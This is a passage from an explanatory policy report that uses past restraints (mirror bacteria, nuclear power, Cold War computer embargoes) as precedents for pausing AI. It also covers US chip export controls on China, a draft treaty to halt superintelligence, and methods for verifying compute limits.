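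The newest case is mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Scientists who warned about them explain in Think Global Health that all known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and uses "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking an effective defence.

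In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned in the journal Science against making mirror bacteria, and supported the warning with a 300-page technical report. A few scientists had hoped to make them eventually, partly to manufacture drugs. Mirror versions of some proteins last longer in the body, according to Science Focus. But chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so medicine loses fairly little by giving up the bacteria.

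By December 2026, the restraint on mirror life consisted of warnings, funding decisions and meetings, with no treaty. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for work aimed at mirror organisms. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one of several workshops on the subject. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, asks what people are doing to prevent a catastrophe. In June, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) still described scientists as pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

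One expert quoted by AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, thought the warning should have discussed in more depth how the immune system might respond and which existing drugs might work. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. A ban on living mirror cells would be clear, but the UN's scientific advisory board noted in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the parts, including enzymes. One proposal, in slides on the National Academies website, is to prevent the construction of mirror genomes and monitor purchases of short strands of mirror DNA.

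It is too early to count this as a success, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium today. But scientists did give up one of their own goals before it became profitable, when few careers and no companies depended on it.

### Nuclear power, and whether growth needs every technology

Nuclear power had customers, companies and government support when opposition began. In the United States, protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. Safety rules then became stricter and often changed while plants were under construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The only reactors started after 1978 that the country has completed are two at Vogtle, Georgia, begun in 2013. High interest rates and slower growth in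 electricity demand, as well as regulation, led utilities to cancel orders.

Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and shut its four plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring it back, but 94 per cent of voters rejected this in a 2011 referendum. After the Fukushima accident in Japan that year, Germany decided on its final phase-out, and it closed its last plants in April 2023. France still gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and China and India are building more. Opponents stopped nuclear power in some countries and changed who built it, but they did not end it worldwide.

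They probably slowed its improvement too. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity cut construction costs by a constant fraction. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose instead. Korzekwa infers that limits on using a technology can also limit its development. That might apply to AI, but a developer can test and improve a model in its own laboratory without selling it.

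Heninger uses this history to answer people who think a long halt to AI would end in disaster. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said the choice is to make advanced AI go well "or we wait for the asteroid to hit", and the writer Scott Alexander, who thought catastrophe or steep decline within a century was more likely than not if AI never came. Heninger asks what someone in 1978 would have expected if told that no new American nuclear plant would be built until 2023. Nuclear power was supposed to be the energy of the future, so that person might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, ordinary regulation stifled the nuclear industry while the rest of the economy carried on.

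The figures mostly support him. AI Impacts estimates that if the United States had cheaper nuclear plants and used them instead of coal to generate a fifth of its electricity, it would save about $16 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its economic output, which roughly tripled between 1978 and 2023 after inflation. The loss in health was larger, because the same switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. At $10 million per death, roughly the value American agencies use, that loss comes to $200 billion a year, but hardly any of it would appear in growth statistics.

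J. Storrs Hall, an engineer, gives a much higher estimate of the damage in *Where Is My Flying Car?* He argues that American energy use per person grew steadily for generations until the 1970s, then stagnated because of regulation and hostility to nuclear power, and that this stagnation held back transport, manufacturing and much else. Productivity growth did slow in the 1970s, but it also slowed in France, which was building reactors rapidly, so a shortage of nuclear plants cannot be the main explanation.

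A better reply to Heninger is that nuclear power had substitutes. Factories run just as well on electricity from coal or gas, but nothing else obviously does what advanced AI might do for research and office work. Forgoing advanced AI could therefore be a much larger sacrifice than forgoing nuclear power. Even so, economies would lose extra growth rather than collapse, since they grew for two centuries without AI.

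Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Heninger cites Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who fear that only a worldwide police state could maintain a long ban, because research would move to permissive countries and better algorithms might eventually let people build advanced AI on a personal computer. He answers that clusters of innovation are hard to rebuild elsewhere, and that preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread once everyone can copy it. His example is that Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. This answer is weaker for AI, because the United States and China both already have strong research clusters. France was also able to keep building reactors without stealing technology from America.

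Heninger limits the claim to pauses comparable in length to past ones, and most global pauses have lasted about fifty years. He thinks this record is useful evidence about a pause of a century, but says there is much less evidence about a pause of a thousand years.

### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Who could gain by breaking the restraint | Would others notice? | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
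|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | States that feel threatened | Usually, because plants are large and tests are detectable | Since 1970, with four new nuclear states | Insecurity and foreign help |
| Biological weapons | Armed forces | Rarely | In the US since 1969; in the Soviet Union, not at all | Secret Soviet violation |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Lords who might rebel | Yes, at the licensed workshops | About 250 years, but only partly | Foreign warships |
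| Recombinant DNA | The first laboratory to publish | Yes, on publication | Seven months | Agreed safety rules |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Clinics and ambitious scientists | Often only after a birth | Cloning: since 1997; editing: until 2018 | He Jiankui's experiment |
| Mirror bacteria | Few people so far | Uncertain | Since 2024 | Still holding, but nobody can make one yet |
| Nuclear power | Utilities and their customers | Immediately | Decades in some countries | Demand for reliable, low-carbon power |

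The nuclear-weapons row starts with the year the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The four new states are India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, although South Africa has since disarmed.

### Which of these features AI has

Restraint lasted longest where a defector had little to gain. Human cloning has hardly any customers, and mirror bacteria have none. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each improved model and use the money to build the next. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to assemble and had no profitable uses along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. He finds both conditions absent or weaker in AI. Nuclear power is the main exception, since countries gave up billions of dollars a year. But utilities there could keep selling electricity from other sources, and a regulator who blocked a reactor took no blame for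 deaths from coal smoke. Korzekwa thinks this lopsided blame explains a good deal of why regulators say no. An AI regulator with the power to refuse permission might have the same bias, if governments created one.

Governments have sometimes given up technologies with military value, but usually when they had another way to protect themselves. Japan and West Germany went without nuclear weapons while alliances with the United States protected them. The United States gave up biological weapons, which seemed unnecessary when it had nuclear ones. It is hard to name a comparable substitute for a country that fears its rival's AI. A promise to share the benefits of AI would do more to make up for lost income than to reduce fear of attack.

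Large data centres are about as hard to hide as enrichment plants, but research on algorithms is as easy to hide as germ research. *The Closing Window* proposes putting every cluster of AI chips above a certain size in a monitored data centre, and restricting research that improves general AI capabilities or lets developers train a model across many scattered sites. The first rule copies the part of arms control that worked fairly well. The second would be about as hard to check as the Biological Weapons Convention, unless researchers came forward as Pasechnik did.

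A clear rule also helps, because people can agree when someone has broken it. Few people would dispute that a cloned baby or a nuclear explosion violates a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, permits work for protective and other peaceful purposes, so a violation can depend on what a laboratory intends. A limit on training compute would be clear, but governments would have to renegotiate it as algorithms improved. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built reactor is unmistakable.

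AI also lacks most of the taboo that discourages work on these other technologies. Korzekwa regards social norms as one of the main influences on whether people pursue a technology, and geoengineering suggests that a few people can uphold or break such a norm. Climate scientists largely avoided the subject until Paul Crutzen, a prominent colleague, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Such a taboo works best while a field is small, but AI research is already a large field in which many people have built careers. An accident could turn the public against AI, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power, but such reactions are hard to predict or direct.

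Critics of the nuclear comparison see these differences as a reason to drop it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz replies that the differences can make a precedent useful, because they help identify which policies would fail for AI. They matter most in judging how effective a ban must be. Two nuclear plants carry about twice the risk of one, so a ban that stops most plants removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a restraint as effective as the one on nuclear weapons, which nine countries have instead of twenty or thirty, would not be enough to prevent disaster, though it could delay one. In none of the seven cases did the whole world permanently give up a technology that was both feasible and very valuable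 to its owner, but in several, countries went without one for decades.

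## Export controls as a test of slowing a rival's computing

In most of those cases people gave up a technology they could have built themselves, but governments have also tried to stop others from building one. An *export control* is a government rule that forbids selling certain goods abroad or requires a licence to do so. Western governments have twice used export controls to try to slow a rival's computing, first against the Soviet bloc and, since October 2022, against China. These two efforts are the closest anyone has come to an experiment on halting progress in computing.

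### What the West withheld from the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 and dissolved it in 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal organisation. Each member ran its own controls and used the committee to coordinate them. Members could request exceptions for particular sales, including those of computers.

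CoCom allowed exports of computers below a performance limit, and it raised the limit as Western machines improved. According to Tech Insider's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, the members raised the limit by 50 per cent in 1984, which probably freed some of IBM's 4300 series for sale. They also widened the embargo on designs and blueprints, because a country with the know-how can make its own machines. Until then only the United States had tight legal controls on know-how. CoCom was therefore trying to keep Soviet computing some years behind rather than stop it.

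### How far behind the Soviet Union fell

When the controls began, Soviet engineers were close to the leaders. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, recounts that they had a working stored-program electronic computer in 1951, two years after Britain and one year after the United States. No other country in continental Europe had built one. But by the mid-1960s the United States was far ahead. IBM made more than 14,000 transistor computers of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The main Soviet machine of the period had no transistor version until late 1964, and Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 machines in total, counting both versions, in about 15 years.

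In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy the architecture of the System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. They announced production of their version, called Ryad, in 1972. As Goodman points out, the copying took them about as long as the original work had taken IBM.

The Soviet lag in computing was still growing in the 1980s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated it at three to five years for memory chips, four to six for microprocessors and about ten for magnetic disks. An American company had delivered a commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. *Time* had reported a lag of three to ten years.

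The difference in quantity was much larger. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

### Controls or central planning

CoCom was in force throughout, so the timing of the lag cannot show what caused it. But Goodman and the CIA both put most of the blame on the Soviet system. Goodman argues that the Soviet Union failed to use much of the Western technology it could have had, partly because it would not let its specialists travel. He also thinks the Soviet military could have had better transistor computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them. The CIA's main list of causes omits the Western embargo but includes rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control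 of information.

Even when the Soviet Union could buy foreign computing technology, it could still struggle to use it. A Japanese company built it a complete factory for plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The company stopped making plated-wire memory itself that same year. The factory could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5 per cent of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metal.

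The controls still had some effect. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, finds that changes in Western controls during the 1960s led to corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. The CIA also expected further Soviet progress to depend heavily on Western and Japanese equipment, bought or stolen, which suggests that withholding it hindered that progress.

In Western Europe, a rough comparison, computer makers faced no embargo and still struggled to compete with American companies, but businesses could buy American machines. The embargo may therefore have limited the computers that Soviet organisations could use more than those that Soviet factories could design. It did little to limit software. Goodman saw no effective way to keep IBM's programs from the Soviet bloc, because thousands of customers around the world already had them.

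Nobody has convincingly estimated how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. Central planning probably caused most of it, and *Soviets May Catch Up In Computers* (Reppert, 1988) reported that an American scientific panel expected Mikhail Gorbachev's economic reforms to help Soviet computer makers eventually meet demand. China is less handicapped by central planning, so similar controls might delay it less.

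The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only a few, but that everyone else went short. A government determined to build a dangerous AI system would give it the same priority. But a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so a shortage that barely affected a Soviet missile laboratory could seriously delay an AI project.

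### American rules on chips for China

US export controls on China aim to limit the compute Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls and has changed direction several times.

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
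| October 2023 | Tightened the limits after Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, made slightly weaker chips that complied with them |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
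| July 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again |
| December 2025 | Agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies, and repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the latest change requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on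 physical shipments.

The Chinese government has also restricted the trade. It has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reports in The Information and The New York Times. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it was halting all sales to China. Some of China's chip shortage is therefore its own government's choice, which makes the effect of the American rules harder to measure.

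### The gap in hardware

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside.

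Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Their 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2, so the gap is very large even at the top of the range. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

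Huawei's chips are weaker and scarcer than Nvidia's. Its 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 does about two and a half times the work of an H100. Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or around three-fifths of the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, and they name export controls as the main obstacle to Huawei catching up. The gap may widen. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about 100 times as much compute as Huawei.

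### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also have Nvidia chips. They bought some before the rules tightened, or bought weaker versions while those were legal, and others were smuggled in. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is higher than the number of chips at Horinger, but the wide range means the true number is very uncertain.

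Renting chips abroad has probably mattered more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays an estimate in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of one million H100s abroad in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it predates the November rule. According to Parekh, Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing from data centres outside China and relied on it to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

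China's share of the world's compute is hard to estimate for the same reason. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that about 15 per cent of total performance was in China and 75 per cent in the United States. The survey covered only a minority of the world's machines and counted them by location, so a machine in Malaysia rented to a Chinese customer did not count towards China's share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless suppliers have to identify their customers. Inspectors checking a joint limit on AI would need the same information.

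### Models only months behind

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2026, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at about three to six months, according to Parekh. They were talking among themselves, so they had little reason to boast, but the figure is third-hand.

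By the earlier calculation, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need over two years to match a leader that had stopped. Chinese companies have stayed within months of American developers, who have not stopped. This is partly because the Chinese companies' own compute, including what they rent, has grown. They can also learn from whoever is ahead.

The most direct way to learn is *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, university researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company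 Alibaba. The researchers could reuse each answer without having the American model solve the problem again.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible, which implies that distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months. That is a lot in this industry, but it does not explain most of their ability to keep up. Distillation also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced chips to train on the results.

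### Did the controls work or backfire?

Supporters of the controls point to China's limited capacity to make AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027. It also estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, a strict control on one type of chip could deny China as much computing power as it would produce in two or three years.

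Critics think the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese companies turning to domestic chips and to models that need less compute. A Huawei executive quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs.

China has made progress with its own AI chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Running a trained model, however, is easier to move to new chips than training one. Huawei has also trained a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on its own chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). But in *Why China isn't about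 to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects most Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Quartz (2026) notes that outsiders don't know how much of DeepSeek V4's training used Huawei chips and how much used Nvidia's.

The executive's claim is hard to believe while Huawei cannot meet demand at home. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad. The more modest claim, that the controls sped up a domestic industry, is plausible because the controls removed Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market, and customers with no alternative will put up with bad software and help fix it. But Chinese chip development began years before the controls, and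 the government would probably have promoted it anyway.

Both sides can be right, because the controls may have set back China's chip supply by several years but its best models by only months. The controls did not cause all of that gap in models, since American developers were already ahead in 2022. Comparing the best models also leaves out how many copies each country can run. A country short of chips may have an excellent model but be unable to use it throughout its economy, much as the Soviet Union could equip its priority laboratories but not its factories. That limit is important to anyone concerned with jobs, while the delay of a few months matters more to anyone who fears a single very powerful system.

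### What a one-sided control can show about a shared limit

An export control is designed to change who has a technology and need not reduce the total amount. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China but sold about $650 million of them elsewhere. Its revenue from data-centre computing was 50 per cent higher than a year before. The world kept adding compute quickly while China's share fell, so these controls don't show what would happen if everyone's growth slowed at once.

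A shared limit could hold back a follower more effectively than these controls have. Chinese developers distil American models because newer and stronger ones keep appearing. If the leaders also stopped, a country that broke the agreement could copy models up to the level of the last one released, but would have to do original work to go further. Goodman found that the Soviet Union, after deciding to copy proven Western systems, had to wait for the West before taking its next step. Countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies could legally rent American chips until November, might also join the agreement.

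A shared limit would be harder in other ways. The United States can refuse to sell chips to China, but no foreign supplier could easily do the same to the United States, so American developers would have to hold themselves back or obey their own government. The government's record over the past four years is not encouraging. Washington loosened controls on a rival within months of tightening them, partly because an American company was losing sales. It would face much more pressure over a rule that stopped all its AI companies from growing.

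The controls may also have made an agreement harder to reach. A cap that froze each country's compute at its present level would preserve the American lead, and China could see it much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Letting China catch up before the cap took effect would be fairer, but the United States would have to give up the advantage it imposed the controls to protect.

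## Whether the supply of advanced chips can be stopped and checked

Export controls keep chips from one country, but a worldwide restraint on computing would have to limit what anyone could make or use. In 2012, ten years before the American controls on China, Gwern Branwen asked in *Slowing Moore's Law* whether governments could impose such a limit by regulating chip factories.

### Gwern's argument and how it has held up

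Gwern was mainly concerned with *whole brain emulation*, a detailed copy of a human brain running as software. He reasoned that emulation would need enormous computing power, which would require many more years of improvement in chips and ever more advanced factories to make them. Those factories were so few and expensive that governments could control them and, by acting together, delay emulation. The estimates he used for its computing needs ranged from 10¹⁸ operations per second, which supercomputers would reach by 2019, to 10⁴³, which they would reach by 2111. He did not argue that governments should do this, because more expensive computing would slow economic growth and so lead to more deaths from poverty.

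Gwern's best evidence was the cost of chip factories. A leading one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC expected to spend $26 billion on one planned for 2015, roughly the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Twenty companies could make chips with older 130-nanometre features, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres. Gwern attributed this to economies of scale, so he thought a ban would not simply move production into small hidden workshops. If it did, he argued, their chips would be so expensive that progress would slow anyway.

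Moore's law had held for sixty years, but he noted that nobody had seriously tried to stop it in that time and that governments had subsidised it. (One of his precedents for deliberate technological decline, Tokugawa Japan's guns, is weaker than he supposed.)

Some readers objected that investors would replace any factory that closed, as long as they expected a new one to make money. That is a good reason to expect little from a temporary disruption, but a lasting ban would remove the expected profit. Another reader thought the industry could survive much higher costs because many customers would pay ten times as much for a chip. Gwern replied that the most expensive Intel processor he could find for sale cost about $1,050, which suggested a limit to what buyers would pay. The reader was closer to the truth, since by 2025 an Nvidia H100 cost around $31,000 and AI companies were buying as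 many as they could get. A third objection was that better computers also help people fight disease and other dangers, which bears on whether to slow computing rather than whether governments could.

Gwern's first claim, that advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing, has held up better than he had reason to expect, since he thought AI built from scratch might need far less than an emulated brain. His claim that it also depends on new chip factories is weaker, because developers need new factories to keep expanding but can train frontier models with the chips they already have. Factories for the best chips have become even more concentrated. Export rules have shown that governments can withhold chip-making equipment from a rival, but no government has yet limited the output of its own leading factories.

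### Where AI chips come from now

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how concentrated the supply of advanced chips was in late 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI.

| Stage | Who did it |
|---|---|
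| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90 per cent of the market |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor | Two or three companies |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, for the vast majority |

Most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. The main exception is China's separate, much smaller supply chain.

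With so few companies involved, production would be fairly easy to monitor, and a secret copy of the whole supply chain would be very hard to build. Inspectors could also ignore most of the chip industry, because they could tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and its special circuits for multiplying matrices.

One difficulty is that most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. But Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

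The finished chips go to data centres, which are easiest to find when they are large. One H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Most of the world's AI computing power is in large sites, so governments could account for most of it quickly and still miss many small clusters.

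### The fullest proposal for a halt

Scher and colleagues drafted a complete treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent superintelligence. It would restrict training and research but let people keep using existing AI. They call their numbers best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval and monitoring above 10²² |
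| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Clusters of chips | Anything more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site |
| Deadline | 120 days to find, list and move these clusters, with an updated list every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 such inspections per country per year |
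| Disputes | A reply within 36 hours and an explanation within five days |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice |

The training limit is below what leading developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep running those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further.

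The limit on clusters follows from the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the banned level. An unmonitored group with that many chips could therefore do some small-scale training. The largest data centre in the world could reach the banned level in about 15 minutes, so a large site that escaped monitoring even briefly could break the treaty.

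Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many, according to the paper. But a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s is over the limit, so many universities and small companies would have to put their machines in monitored centres and use them remotely. The deadline also looks unrealistic. The treaty text allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but the paper's own timetable has clusters of 100 H100s registered around day 100 and those of 16 only in the second year.

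Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked each one from production to installation. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual output. Inspectors would check that the chips in data centres were running only permitted work, and if they couldn't confirm this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Better algorithms could undo the limits on chips, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom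 a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Those groups are small enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the relevant hardware companies have roughly a million employees.

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They argue that the treaty would have to cover the whole world. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

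### Enforcing it against outsiders and founders

Countries that refused to join the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, although they could still rent monitored chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy them by military force. A country that left the treaty would have to give up its large clusters and would remain subject to the same measures.

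Past attempts at this kind of enforcement have had mixed results. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Threats of force would be most credible against small countries without nuclear weapons, which are also the least likely to build frontier AI.

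The treaty would be much weaker against its two founders. Inspecting a suspected site would require the agreement of the whole governing council, at first only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the treaty, has a stronger rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Either founder could also block a formal finding that it had cheated. Each would have to rely on its own spies and the threat to resume the race, much like cartel members with no outside authority to punish a cheat. Negotiators could strengthen the voting rule, but a great power might refuse to sign a treaty that let others inspect its military sites against its will.

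### What inspectors could do today

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need before they could order a halt. It distinguishes three capacities: restricting the training of new models, the further training of existing ones, and inference. Governments that acted early might need only the first, but once somebody had trained a dangerous model, governments would also need to control its use.

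The paper grades the technological readiness of 35 measures that could provide these capacities. They cover the location, manufacture and use of chips, the oversight of AI companies, the security of models, and research. Fifteen are highly ready, meaning that no technical obstacle remains. These include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and verifying that a factory has shut down. Twelve more need significant work. The other eight, including several that would let a chip report its location or restrict its own use, lack working prototypes. The grades are preliminary and don't account for politics, so espionage and the tracking of researchers both count as highly ready.

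Since then, researchers have worked on tools that would need fewer inspectors and reveal less to them. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people building these tools as a small group of engineers.

One tool checks where a chip is by timing its replies to servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The timing does not show what the chip is doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and guided video tours of a data centre as fairly well established but more intrusive. The paper proposes using such methods to enforce export controls first, which would also test them for a later agreement on AI.

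*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another design that addresses that problem. An inspector records a *hash* of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. This is a short code calculated from the data, and it is practically impossible to find different data that gives the same code. The operator declares what its chips were doing and must later show that this work matches the recorded traffic. The inspector can then detect undeclared work without reading all the data as it passes, but somebody else still has to judge whether the declared work is allowed.

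Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who found that the strictest level of auditing, meant to detect active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A determined government might evade any one of these methods, so most proposals combine several with intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers.

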